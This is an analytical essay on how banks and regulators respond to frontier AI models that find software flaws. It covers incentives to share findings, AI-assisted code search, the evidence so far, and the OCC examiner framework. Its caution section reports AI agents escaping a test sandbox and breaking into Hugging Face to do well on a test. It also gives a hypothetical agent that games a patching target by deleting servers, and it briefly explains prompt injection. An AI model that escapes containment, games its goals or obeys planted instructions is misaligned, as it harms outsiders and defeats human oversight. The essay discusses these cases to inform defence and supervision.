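The ECB told banks without access not to wait for it. It asked them to look for vulnerabilities, even minor ones, with the AI tools they already had, and to prepare for a greater chance of severe disruption. This was sound advice, since GPT-5.5 was publicly available and did about as well as Mythos Preview on AISI's short tasks. A public model could probably have found the mismatch in the invented payment gateway by reading its code. But it might have refused to write the order with two amounts that proves the flaw is real, leaving the bank's staff to write it. Doing this for several hundred suspected flaws would take a lot of extra work.

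### Why banks search and report too little

Giving every bank a strong model would not be enough. When one bank finds a flaw in shared software, much of the benefit goes to other banks, as with security spending in general. Economists call such effects on others externalities. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that banks may therefore spend too little on finding and reporting flaws.

The forty banks with the same payment gateway can illustrate this. Suppose a thorough search of the gateway costs c = $200,000, mostly for experts who check what the model reports. Suppose also that finding and fixing the flaws lowers each bank's expected losses by b = $30,000. One bank acting alone compares b with c and finds that it would lose $170,000. For all N = 40 banks together, the comparison is between N·b and c:

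40 × $30,000 = $1.2 million, against a cost of $200,000

The search costs $200,000 and is worth $1.2 million to the 40 banks combined, but no bank has a reason to pay for it alone because each would get only $30,000 of the benefit. The same is true of any search that costs between $30,000 and $1.2 million. If the banks split the $200,000 bill equally, each pays $5,000 and has a net gain of $25,000.

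Reporting has a similar problem. A bank that has found the double-amount flaw can remove most of its own risk by having staff check suspicious orders by hand. Reporting the flaw would mostly benefit the other thirty-nine banks, but the bank that reports it has to write it up, answer the supplier's questions and perhaps explain to customers why it was exposed.

The argument is weaker in two cases. A very large bank might save $300,000 from the search, so it would pay for the search alone, and other banks would benefit if it reported its findings. A software company also has a reason to search, because it could lose all forty customers after an attack. But many open-source components have no such owner. Volunteers maintain them and aren't paid for the losses they prevent.

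Subsidies can help by lowering c, the cost of searching. Anthropic gives Glasswing members free usage, and in August it announced a further $35 million in credits for organisations that help to secure open-source software. Aldasoro and colleagues recommend coordinated scanning and information-sharing, which split the cost among those who benefit. The argument explains why sharing should help, but they don't estimate how much searching banks fail to do, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

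### How authorities organise the sharing

Several countries have set up groups for this purpose or given new work to old ones. Crisanto and colleagues describe most of them:

| Place | Arrangement | Who takes part | What they share or coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Gold Eagle clearing house | Government and operators of critical infrastructure, including banks | Finding, confirming and patching flaws |
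| Hong Kong | Task Force on AI-Driven Cyber Risks | Public and private experts | Warnings about attackers and their methods |
| Singapore | Taskforce of the Monetary Authority of Singapore and the Association of Banks | Supervisor and banks | Ways to use AI in defence, and guidance on attacks |
| Japan | Public-private working group | Financial institutions, technology firms, government agencies and the central bank | A common understanding of the threats |
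| United Kingdom | CMORG | Banks, insurers, market infrastructures and authorities | Voluntary guidance and joint projects |
| Australia | APRA's request to early users of frontier models | Organisations with early access and their peers | Lessons for defence, and information about flaws |

Gold Eagle comes closest to what the BIS economists recommend. A US executive order, *Promoting advanced artificial intelligence innovation and security*, created it as a central point for reports about software flaws. If forty banks run the same search on the same program, such a body can notice the overlap, have one team confirm any flaw and press the supplier for a patch. The order also gives eligible banks more access to the government's security tools, which may help small banks most. Companies take part voluntarily, since the order doesn't require developers to get a licence for their models.

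The Asian groups and CMORG mainly exchange warnings, methods and advice. This makes it easier for each bank to defend itself, because it can copy a procedure that works instead of inventing one. But it only partly solves the problem of unreported flaws, since a bank can attend every meeting without disclosing what it finds.

APRA's request addresses that problem and also softens the effects of restricted access, because if one Australian bank has Mythos, its competitors can benefit from what it learns. But APRA has encouraged the sharing rather than ordered it. A bank with early access has an advantage over its rivals, and it has little reason to spend money helping them because of the externality. Glasswing members' promise to share as far as they are able has the same weakness.

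Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that such arrangements would work better if members had legal protection, so that a bank that admits to a flaw doesn't risk a lawsuit. Members also need secure channels, common terms for describing flaws, and some assurance that the others will share in return. Rivalry between governments limits how much they will tell each other about attackers.

So far the groups have produced mostly documents. CMORG issued its guidance in June, and in August APRA and Australia's markets regulator published a checklist for company boards and lessons from a series of industry roundtables. Crisanto and colleagues do not say how many flaws any of the groups has passed on, or how many attacks shared warnings have stopped. Anthropic has published more, including a count of 10,000 serious flaws that its partners had found by May, but that figure does not show how much non-members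 learned from the findings. The case for the groups therefore rests on the economic argument for now.

### The danger of sharing an unpatched flaw

A flaw without a patch is most dangerous when many people know about it and few can do anything about it. Each bank that receives the details is one more place from which they can leak, through a careless email, a dishonest employee or an intruder who is already reading the security team's messages. If each of n recipients has a chance q of leaking the details before the patch is ready, the chance of at least one leak is

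1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 0.5%, an invented figure, then telling one software company about a flaw carries a 0.5% risk of a leak. The risk rises to 18% for forty banks and 63% for 200 organisations, about the size of Project Glasswing in June. In October, the PHP flaws leaked early even though the people involved were trying to keep them secret. A central store of unpatched flaws would also be an attractive target for a hostile state, so a clearing house needs better security than most of its members have.

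Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for many of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found before releasing their descriptions. Each hash is a short code computed from a flaw's full description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once a patch exists and Anthropic releases the description, anyone can check that it matches the hash. A match proves that Anthropic knew of the flaw when it published the hash, but the hash doesn't protect anyone in the meantime.

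A group can also send out a protective measure without explaining the flaw. In the gateway case, it could tell all forty banks to hold certain orders for a manual check. But an instruction to hold every order with two amounts would reveal the flaw. A broader instruction, such as checking all orders above $50,000, would reveal less but delay many more payments.

How widely to share findings depends on what the recipients can do with them. Telling a bank about a flaw probably lowers the total risk if the bank can block the attack within hours, even with some chance of a leak. But if the bank can only wait for the supplier's patch, sharing the details adds to the danger without protecting it.

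## The case for rapid adoption by defenders

A bank can use a frontier model to search its own software for flaws and to watch its network for intruders. The argument for rapid adoption is mostly about finding flaws, because attackers can't exploit a flaw that the bank has already fixed.

### How a bank searches its own software

The most detailed public account of such a search comes from Cloudflare, which protects millions of internet applications. *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (Bourzikas, 2026) describes how the company ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. A bank could follow much the same steps. Suppose it has written a program that lets customers change their daily payment limit.

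The bank can sensibly start by searching programs that move money or that outsiders can reach over the internet. It first copies the code to test machines with no connection to live payments or customer data, because the agents will carry out attacks there.

Telling one agent to find flaws works poorly. Bourzikas estimates that a single session on 100,000 lines of code usefully covers perhaps a tenth of a percent of what an attacker could target. At Cloudflare, one agent first maps the code and notes where outside data enters. About fifty agents then work in parallel, each looking for one type of attack in one area. At a bank, one of them might check only whether the program confirms who is making a request. It might find that the program checks that the user has logged in but not that the account belongs to that user. The agent could then demonstrate the flaw by sending a request from one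 test customer that raises another's limit.

A second agent then tries to disprove the finding. It can't report flaws of its own, so its only task is to look for mistakes. Cloudflare found this much more effective than telling the first agent to be careful, since models asked to find bugs will report some even if the code has none. Other agents merge duplicate reports and check whether an outsider could reach each flaw. The bank's staff then rank the remaining flaws. The payment-limit flaw ranks high because any customer, or a thief with one customer's password, could use it.

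The model can also draft the patch, which here only has to check that the account belongs to the user. When Cloudflare let the model write some patches, a few went out that fixed the original bug but broke something else. The bank therefore has to test ordinary uses as well as the attack. In this case the new check might lock out parents who manage their children's accounts.

After installing the patch, the staff repeat the attack to make sure it fails, then have the agents look for the same mistake in other programs. They also search again when the code changes or a better model comes out, which takes less work to set up than the first search. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes swapping in a new model as trivial once the rest of the process exists.

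### Watching for intruders and analysing attacks

Adrian and colleagues list four other defensive uses: spotting unusual behaviour on a network, catching fraud and stolen accounts, helping respond to attacks, and reporting on cyber risk to managers. Suppose an employee's account logs in at night from a new device, opens a database it has never used and copies a large file. Each event may be harmless, and a busy analyst might see only one. An agent that reads all the records can connect the three and ask the analyst whether to block the account. Afterwards it can put the events in order and list every machine the intruder accessed.

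There is some evidence that AI saves defenders time. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and to analyse more than 17,000 events in hours rather than days, as Crisanto and colleagues report. In banking, Anthropic says Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Anthropic doesn't name the bank or say whether its ordinary fraud checks would have caught the transfer.

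### What banks have disclosed

Banks have published much less than Cloudflare. On their April earnings calls, executives of JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley discussed testing Mythos, according to *Myth or Modern Threat?*, a note by the cyber insurer Trium Cyber. JPMorgan's technology leaders also published a memo that month recommending ten actions. Rollings (2026), in *JPMorgan's Mythos memo is the one you should actually read*, calls it the most specific guidance since Mythos appeared. But the memo advises other companies and doesn't report results from JPMorgan's own tests.

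Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, said in May that the bank could probably handle the vulnerabilities in its own applications in "a year or so", according to American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'*. He also wanted the big banks to work together on patching the open-source programs they all use. In October he said AI-related cyber risk had increased tenfold, according to The News International's *Jamie Dimon warns Anthropic Mythos sent AI cyber risk up '10-fold'* (2026).

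Bank of America's effort to patch software flaws, for which it hired 1,000 contractors, added hundreds of millions of dollars to its third-quarter expenses, according to Slashdot's *Bank of America Hired 1,000 Contractors to Patch Software Flaws* (2026), which cites CNBC. A bank is unlikely to spend that much on false alarms, so the models probably exposed a lot of work that needed doing.

There is even less public detail about Japan's largest banks. Digital Watch's *Financial institutions increase cyber defences following AI security findings* reports that banks in Japan, Europe and the United States are reviewing old systems and speeding up repairs, but it names none of them. Banks have good reason not to disclose flaws they haven't fixed, but as a result, the evidence on how well these searches work comes almost entirely from technology companies.

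### What the searches found

| Measure | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws found by about 50 Glasswing partners, to 22 May | More than 10,000 | Anthropic, which sells the model |
| Bugs found in Cloudflare's critical systems, to 22 May | 2,000, of which 400 serious | Anthropic, which sells the model |
| Suspected flaws in open-source code, to 2 November | 37,966 | Anthropic, which sells the model |
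| Of these, reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376, of which 6,009 real (94.2%) | Anthropic, which hired the firms |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087, of which 629 patched | Anthropic, which sells the model |
| Security fixes in Firefox in April | 423, up from 76 in March | Mozilla, which used the model |

"Serious" here means high or critical severity. The November figures come from a public dashboard by Anthropic (2026) and include flaws of every severity.

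The models find flaws far faster than people fix them. Maintainers have patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic has reported. In May they had patched 75 of 530 serious ones, or one in seven. Many more patches soon followed, as Anthropic expected, but the number of reports grew at least as fast. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

The 94.2% share of real flaws makes the results look slightly better than they are. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the figure includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of its reports directly to maintainers without the outside check.

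Claude's severity ratings are a bigger problem. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' for flaws that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic's outside reviewers had confirmed 62.4% of Claude's serious findings as both real and serious, which suggests that roughly four in ten are minor or not real.

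Garrity, whose company sells data on vulnerabilities, also doubts the share of reported flaws that Anthropic says are real, because its ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones. This is weaker evidence, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details. Garrity's better example is cURL, where five reported flaws were in fact one vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms. The security expert Bruce Schneier complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic withholds details and asks people to trust it. Anthropic says that publishing the details before patches are widely installed would put users at risk.

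Firefox provides the best evidence for rapid adoption, because Mozilla counts flaws it has fixed and doesn't sell the model. The sixfold rise in fixes cited by Aldasoro and colleagues compares April with March. March's count was already high compared with the 2025 average of about 21 a month, based on counts Willison gives, because Mozilla had been using an earlier Claude model. Mythos Preview found 271 of the flaws fixed in April's Firefox 150, and Mozilla rated 180 of those high severity. Across all releases and models, AI search accounts for about four fifths of April's fixes. More than 100 people contributed code.

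### The argument and its premises

The case for rapid adoption consists of four premises and a conclusion:

1. Attackers will soon have similar models.
2. The flaws are already in the software.
3. Defenders can inspect their own source code, which attackers usually can't.
4. A flaw fixed now is gone.
5. Delay therefore costs more than the mistakes of an early start.

Among the financial authorities' staff, Aldasoro and colleagues take the strongest position, calling swift adoption of AI to review code and fix flaws "essential". Adrian and colleagues want "machine-speed defense", with people still overseeing it. The ECB was more modest, asking banks to start with the AI tools they already had. Australia's APRA put the idea in the title of a speech, "Fighting fire with fire". The British authorities' position is less clear. The Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury have issued a joint statement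 on the risks and on resilience measures, and the Bank's best-case scenario has defenders fixing flaws before attackers can use them, though the Bank treats that as one of three possibilities.

The first premise has largely come true, now that anyone can download a model about as good as Mythos 5. Attackers also use whatever models are available in the meantime. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive said in May that the company had detected Chinese state-linked attackers trying to use Claude against US technology companies six months earlier.

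There is also good evidence for the second premise, that software flaws exist whether or not anyone uses AI to find them, so a bank doesn't become safer by declining to look. Mozilla's search found bugs that were 15 and 20 years old, and Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD. Mythos Preview also built an exploit for a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices. The exploit would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked legitimate. The library's maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

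The third premise is true of programs that a bank wrote itself. It is false for open-source software, which attackers can read as easily as the bank can. The bank usually doesn't have the source code for software it buys, like the payment gateway, and models can now often work out how a program behaves without it. But a bank knows how it has set up its systems, can test an exact copy of them, and can repair its own code without waiting for anyone. Anthropic reports that companies used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and that they could work this fast mostly because they were fixing their own code.

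Banks face an awkward choice because their advantage over attackers is greatest in their own programs, but a flaw in shared software can harm many more institutions. Dimon's two proposals cover both kinds of software. Each bank would handle its own applications, and the big banks would patch shared programs together.

### Can the supply of flaws run out?

The fourth premise is true of a single flaw, provided that the patch works and every machine gets it. It is less certain for software as a whole, because programmers keep adding new flaws. Suppose a bank's software contains S flaws, the bank removes a share r of them each month, and new code adds a flaws a month. Next month's number is

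(1 − r)·S + a

and in the long run the number settles at a/r. The table starts from an invented stock of 1,000 flaws.

| Share removed each month | New flaws a month | Flaws after one year | Flaws in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 892 | 500 |
| 10% | 10 | 354 | 100 |
| 10% | 30 | 498 | 300 |

Removing flaws faster greatly reduces the number in a bank's software, but that number never reaches zero while new flaws are being added. If AI coding tools lead a bank to write much more code and introduce three times as many flaws, the bank loses a good part of the benefit of faster removal.

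Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defects are finite and that defenders can finally find them all. Mozilla reasons that attackers used to profit from flaws that machines missed but a skilled person could find with months of work, and that they lose this advantage once machines make those flaws easy for everybody to find. Its engineers had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, which suggests that better models won't keep uncovering new kinds. But they add that the argument depends on people still being able to understand the code, and AI-written code could grow beyond their understanding. Two weeks later they wrote that they had not yet found all of Firefox's existing bugs.

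A more lasting remedy is to prove that a program can't have a certain kind of flaw. A test of the payment gateway tries particular orders, and could easily miss the order with two amounts. A proof would establish that for every possible order x,

amount checked(x) = amount sent(x)

Another program then checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote it. Such proofs have long been too expensive for most software. It took 20 person-years to prove that seL4, the core of an operating system, is correct.

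If AI models can write such proofs cheaply, developers could permanently remove whole classes of flaws from some software. But each proof covers only the properties that somebody chose to state, and often only under certain conditions, such as for inputs up to a set size. A proof that rules out memory errors wouldn't have found the gateway's mismatch, because the gateway handles its memory correctly but pays out the wrong sum. Developers also have to redo the proof when they change the code. Banks' own old systems will probably be among the last to benefit, because they often lack any precise statement of what they should do.

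### Does delay cost more than early mistakes?

The case for rapid adoption is much stronger for searching for flaws than for installing patches in a hurry. Once a supplier publishes a patch, attackers can study it, so the bank has little time. If a bank privately finds a flaw in its own program, it can usually take a few days to test the fix because nobody has announced the flaw. Searching early therefore turns some future emergencies into ordinary repairs. The mistakes from a search are mostly false alarms, which waste staff time but don't interrupt payments, as long as the agents stay on the test machines.

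Dimon's estimate also supports an early start. If JPMorgan, with its money and early access, needs about a year to deal with its applications, a bank that waits to start until attackers have equally good models will be exposed for a long time. Kimi K3.1 Pro became available for download six months after Dimon gave his estimate, when JPMorgan was presumably about halfway through.

The argument is weaker for a bank that can't keep up with its repairs, because finding more flaws won't make it safer if it has no one to fix them. Such a bank should search a few important systems and spend the rest of its money on repairs and on limiting what an intruder can reach.

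### Whether attack or defence gains more

The main objection is that cheaper discovery of flaws could favour attackers even if both sides adopt the models equally fast. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. Defenders may also have to spend more on computing power to respond to cheaper and more frequent attacks.

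Suppose a bank has m serious flaws left and an attacker has a chance p of finding each one. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^m

If an attacker has a 10% chance of finding any given flaw, they are almost certain to find at least one of 100. If a bank fixes 90 of them, the attacker still has a 65% chance of finding at least one of the remaining ten.

This calculation is too pessimistic if both sides use similar models, because an attacker's model will probably also miss most of the ten flaws that the bank's model missed. If the attacker's chance of finding each flaw falls to 1%, the chance of finding at least one drops to about 10%. This advantage lasts only until attackers get a better model, so a bank that searches once and stops will gradually lose it. After Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, Mythos Preview found 271 more flaws in time for Firefox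 150.

Finding a flaw is also only the start of most attacks. Firefox has several layers of protection, and attackers generally need to chain flaws together to get through them. Mozilla's records of the AI search contain many attempts to break out by a route that an earlier design change had closed. Inside a bank's network, a single mistake can give the attacker away. If an attack takes 32 steps, like AISI's simulated one, and the bank has a 5% chance of noticing each, it has an 81% chance of noticing at least one. The bank then has to act before the attacker finishes, which is the best argument for using AI to monitor networks as well.

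Bourzikas draws a similar lesson from Cloudflare's search. Some security teams now aim to install a patch within two hours of a flaw's publication, but a team whose tests take a day can do that only by skipping them. He recommends designing systems to limit the damage from a flaw by blocking attacks before they reach the program, keeping the program's parts separate, and installing fixes everywhere at once. Cloudflare sells products that do this, but Mozilla's experience supports the advice.

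The forecasts differ mainly on how quickly defenders will repair and redesign their software. The ESRB expects attackers to gain in the short to medium term and defenders in the long term. Its forecast for attackers depends on repairs staying slow while capable models spread, as is happening now. For defenders to gain later, they must keep access to good models, use them to check new code before release, and remove flaws faster than they add them. Adrian and colleagues are more cautious, warning that AI defences may not fully offset the risk because many institutions lack the data, connected systems and management to use them well.

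Mozilla's prediction that defenders can win "decisively" assumes conditions that few banks meet. Mozilla owns the code it searches, can assign more than a hundred people to the repairs, and sends each new version directly to its users. A bank depends on many suppliers and on systems that it can't easily take offline. Even if Mozilla is right about browsers, it will probably take much longer for defenders to have the advantage in banking.

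## The case for caution, and controls on banks' own use

A bank that uses a frontier model to look for flaws also takes on new risks. An agent may do something nobody asked for, the AI company may hold sensitive information about the bank, and the search uses money and staff that other defences need. Most of these risks are better reasons to limit what the models may do than to avoid using them.

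### Agents that exceed their instructions

In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking skills, AI agents escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face to find information that would help them do well in the test. Crisanto and colleagues, who write for financial supervisors, cite the incident because nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. They see no sign that the models formed a malicious aim. But a model with enough time, computing power and access can pursue a legitimate goal through steps that harm outsiders and that people can no longer effectively oversee. Crisanto and colleagues conclude that a bank should assess a model together with the system around it, including its tools and permissions.

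A bank could run into a milder version of this problem. Suppose it tells an agent to reduce the number of unpatched servers to zero by Friday. The agent could do that by patching them all, but also by switching off any it hasn't patched or deleting them from the inventory.

Limits on access don't fully solve this, because an agent may need the ability to do something that it shouldn't do in a particular case. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that handles invoices and notices that a subscription it needs is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount may both be permitted, but renewing means signing a contract, which the agent hasn't been authorized to do.

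The counterargument is that a bank would not repeat OpenAI's conditions. The company had relaxed its normal safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and given them a great deal of computing power. This is a fair point about ordinary public models, but it is weaker for banks that get approved access, since they are asking for models that refuse less. The incident also shows that "isolated" test machines may not be isolated, even at a leading AI company. OpenAI now suggests combining tests with gradual deployment, close monitoring and the ability to pause or reverse it.

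### Code and lists of flaws in outside hands

To have its code searched by a model that runs on an AI company's computers, a bank has to send the code to those computers. The model then produces a list of weaknesses in the code, often with a demonstration of how to attack each one, and this list is more useful to a thief than the code itself.

The length of that list depends on how fast the bank makes repairs. If it confirms λ flaws a day and takes W days to fix each, the average number of unfixed flaws on the list is

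L = λ · W

Verizon's median time to fix a known exploited flaw is 43 days. A bank that confirms one flaw a day and fixes each at that pace always has about 43 on its list of unfixed flaws, compared with about ten if each fix takes ten days. The list is therefore most valuable to an attacker when a bank finds flaws quickly but fixes them slowly.

The evidence that someone might steal such a list is indirect. Hugging Face reported that the intruding agents gained limited access to internal data sets and credentials, so AI companies can be broken into. But the bank also keeps a copy of the list, and its network may be easier to enter than the AI company's. Sending the code to the AI company creates a second place to steal the list from, where a thief might find many banks' lists at once.

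A bank can reduce the risk by sending only the programs it most needs to check and by agreeing on when the AI company will delete the code and the results. It could also run an open-weight model on its own machines, so nothing leaves the bank. That model would be some months behind the best, and probably Chinese, since the strongest open-weight models come from China.

### Dependence on a few AI companies

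If many banks rely on the same few AI companies, a failure at one company can affect them all, and a government order can cut off their access. The harm to each bank depends on what it uses the model for. A bank that used its model to look for software flaws and lost it for 19 days in June, while the US export controls were in force, would have found some flaws 19 days later. A bank that relies on agents to watch its network can't wait that long, because an intruder may get in during the outage. It needs analysts who can still read the network records themselves, and they will lose that skill if they never practise it.

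Banks that use the same model will also tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose a model misses 30% of the flaws in the payment gateway. If all forty banks search the gateway with that model, they may still miss nearly 30% between them. Adding a second model that also misses 30%, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce the share of flaws missed to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Real models probably share some weaknesses, so the gain would be smaller.

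A bank can make it easier to switch models by keeping its test machines, instructions and checks separate from any one model. Refusing to use the models would not make the bank independent of them, since its security suppliers' products may run on them.

### Reports that use up repair staff's time

Someone has to check each suspected flaw before anyone changes the code. If the same people check and repair, false alarms reduce the number of real flaws they can fix. Suppose a team has H hours a week, needs c hours to check a report and f hours to fix a real flaw, and a share s of the reports is worth fixing. The number of fixes a week is

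F = H / (f + c/s)

The table uses a hypothetical case of 400 hours a week, with four hours per check and 20 hours per fix. The shares come from the evidence on Anthropic's reports.

| Share worth fixing | Where the share comes from | Hours per fixed flaw | Fixes a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | Real flaws of any severity, according to Anthropic's outside reviewers | 24.3 | 16.5 |
| 62% | Flaws the reviewers confirmed as both real and serious | 26.5 | 15.1 |
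| 20% | cURL, where one of five reports was a vulnerability | 40 | 10 |

The difference between the first two rows is small because fixing a flaw takes much longer than dismissing a false report. False reports are a serious problem only when they greatly outnumber real ones, as in the small cURL sample. Having a second agent try to disprove each finding makes such an imbalance less likely.

A bank can also stop its agents when the queue gets too long, while the volunteers who maintain open-source software can't stop strangers from sending reports. The objection therefore applies more to software makers than to banks, but delays still affect banks because they have to wait for those makers' patches.

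### Basic security first

Many security specialists doubt that banks should focus their spending on unknown flaws. Crisanto and colleagues note that weak authentication and known but unpatched flaws remain the leading causes of breaches, and that frontier AI mainly makes existing methods of attack faster and easier. In the Verizon figures they cite, 13% of breaches across all industries start with stolen credentials and 31% with a software vulnerability. The total of 44% is somewhat below the usual claim that "most" breaches begin in these ways, but it would be higher if it included phishing, which attackers often use to steal passwords.

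Searching the bank's own code addresses only a small part of this. Some of the flaws attackers use already have a patch, and others are in software the bank bought. Such a search wouldn't prevent those breaches, but faster patching would prevent some. Multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides the password, makes stolen passwords much less useful and doesn't require a frontier model.

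The best reply is that banks need both basic security measures and AI tools. In a spring 2026 report summarised by the law firm Orrick (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the US bank supervisors, said that banks will be better placed against attackers with AI if they adopt stricter measures, such as multifactor authentication and timely patching, and also use AI tools to support security work and monitor vulnerabilities. The models can also help with the basics, for example by finding servers that lack a patch or accounts protected only by a password.

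Crisanto and colleagues report that even before Mythos appeared, software vulnerabilities had overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way for attackers to get in. Still, a small bank that hasn't yet protected its logins should do so before paying for a search of its code. The case for an early search is much stronger for a bank that already has basic protections in place and writes a lot of its own software.

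### Companies that gain from alarm

AI companies sell the models that they warn about, and some critics accuse Anthropic of spreading fear to draw attention to its products. Crisanto and colleagues cite a count of words the two main companies reportedly used in 2026:

| Word | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 336 | 30 |
| Safeguard | 121 | 33 |
| Vulnerability | 128 | 10 |

These counts are weak evidence of exaggeration because they aren't adjusted for how much each company published, and a company with a large programme for finding vulnerabilities will naturally use the word more often. A better reason for doubt is that much of the evidence on what the models find comes from the companies that sell them.

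Security companies have the same interest. CrowdStrike has predicted that people will find more vulnerabilities in six months than in the previous 30 years. At the 2026 rate of about 310 public disclosures a day, six months would add roughly 57,000, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands already on record. Many flaws stay secret until a patch exists, so the public count doesn't disprove the prediction, but a bank shouldn't base its budget on such a forecast.

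The critics have a weaker case against the central claim, that the models can find and exploit serious flaws. AISI, which has no product to sell, tested this itself, and Mozilla counted the AI-reported bugs it had fixed. Neither result shows how much a particular bank would gain. A bank with doubts can run a short trial on one program and count how many of the reported flaws its own engineers confirm and fix.

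### What US regulators were asking banks

US examiners had raised several of these concerns by the summer. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every routine bank examination. Examiners ask what technical limits a bank has put on its models, how people review the output, and whether there is a kill switch for emergencies. They also ask who can step in when a system fails and whether the bank has a written backup plan.

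Examiners ask whether AI companies and their subcontractors meet security standards like those regulators apply to the bank, and how the bank would separate itself from a supplier whose system had been compromised. Another concern is whether AI tools use information they have no permission to see.

By October the questions had become more specific. According to Anand and colleagues, whose sources were unnamed, three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks:

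- whether they deploy Chinese-developed technology;
- whether they use AI agents in cyber defence;
- whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems.

The question about Chinese technology matters for banks that want to keep their code in-house. A Chinese model that a bank downloads and runs on isolated machines sends nothing to China, unlike an online service that runs there. But the bank must still consider whether the model might miss certain flaws or behave badly in rare situations, which tests can't rule out. A bank that chooses such a model to avoid depending on a US AI company should therefore expect to explain its choice.

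The other two questions are connected because an agent that defends a network needs wide access and has to act fast, and mistakes are hardest to stop under those conditions. The issue will soon affect ordinary business too. Tolomia reports that JPMorgan Chase planned to deploy agents in 2026 that can work for hours without human intervention.

In June, regulators were mostly gathering facts and had not required particular practices. They also had no written guidance that fit these systems. The three federal banking agencies had updated their guidance on model risk (the risk of losses from faulty or misused models) in April, but the guidance did not cover AI agents or generative AI, which produces text or code.

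### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, helps to fill that gap. It is a framework for the agency's own examiners and sets no new rules for banks. The OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Under its permissive wording, a bank "may" document what an agent is for, and its controls "could" become stricter as the possible harm grows. But banks still have a good reason to prepare answers, because the framework shows them what examiners will be thinking about.

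The framework covers AI in normal business, including lending decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. Examiners can also apply it to security agents, because the list of uses is open-ended and the OCC names defence against cyber threats among the benefits. The OCC used AI to help prepare the document, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

Its sixteen components fall under six pillars. Two of them, human controls and cybersecurity, appear under two pillars each.

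| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system or agent may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is wrong | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human controls; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
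| Oversight | Who monitors it and who is accountable | Governance and accountability; human controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure, recover and keep critical work going | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

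The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. A bank may classify a use by its possible consequences, how much authority the system has to act, and how closely people oversee it, rather than by the system's technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists further factors, including whether an action is reversible, how sensitive the data are, and which other systems depend on the result.

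**Human oversight.** The OCC distinguishes two arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the agent acts on its own while a person actively monitors it and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. An employee who may stop an agent but learns of its actions from a report the next morning doesn't have that practical ability. The volume of work also affects the choice, since nobody can carefully approve thousands of actions a day.

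**Cybersecurity.** Morrison Foerster reports that a bank may treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of its attack surface, meaning everything an attacker could try to use. An attacker who takes control of an agent can do whatever the agent can do, so an agent with few permissions can do little harm. One way to take control is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a comment in open-source code.

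The framework puts supplier risk under assurance, next to testing and audit. This makes sense for AI because a supplier may update its model when the bank has changed nothing, so the results of a test the bank ran in October may not apply to the model it uses in November. Banks may need to repeat their tests after updates. Their records of how they use data should cover the prompts, outputs and logs produced in using a model, as well as the material they give it. For a security team, this data includes the list of unfixed flaws.

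The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category. If an AI agent sends a payment to the wrong account, that is an operational risk, just as it would be if an employee had made the mistake. Banks don't have to set a separate limit on the AI risk they will accept, or add up their AI risks across the business.

Michael Hsu, a former head of the OCC, seems to disagree. *Banks Can't Wait on AI, Former OCC Chief Hsu Says*, StationLM's brief summary of his remarks, reports his view that forcing AI into existing categories creates dangerous blind spots. Fifty agents might each look like a small risk in a different department, although all depend on the same model. The OCC's approach avoids a second set of paperwork and makes clear who is responsible for each agent, but makes such a shared weakness easier to miss. The framework partly addresses this by suggesting that internal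 reports may include concentrations. A bank can also keep one inventory of which model each agent uses, without creating a new risk category.

### One bank, two uses

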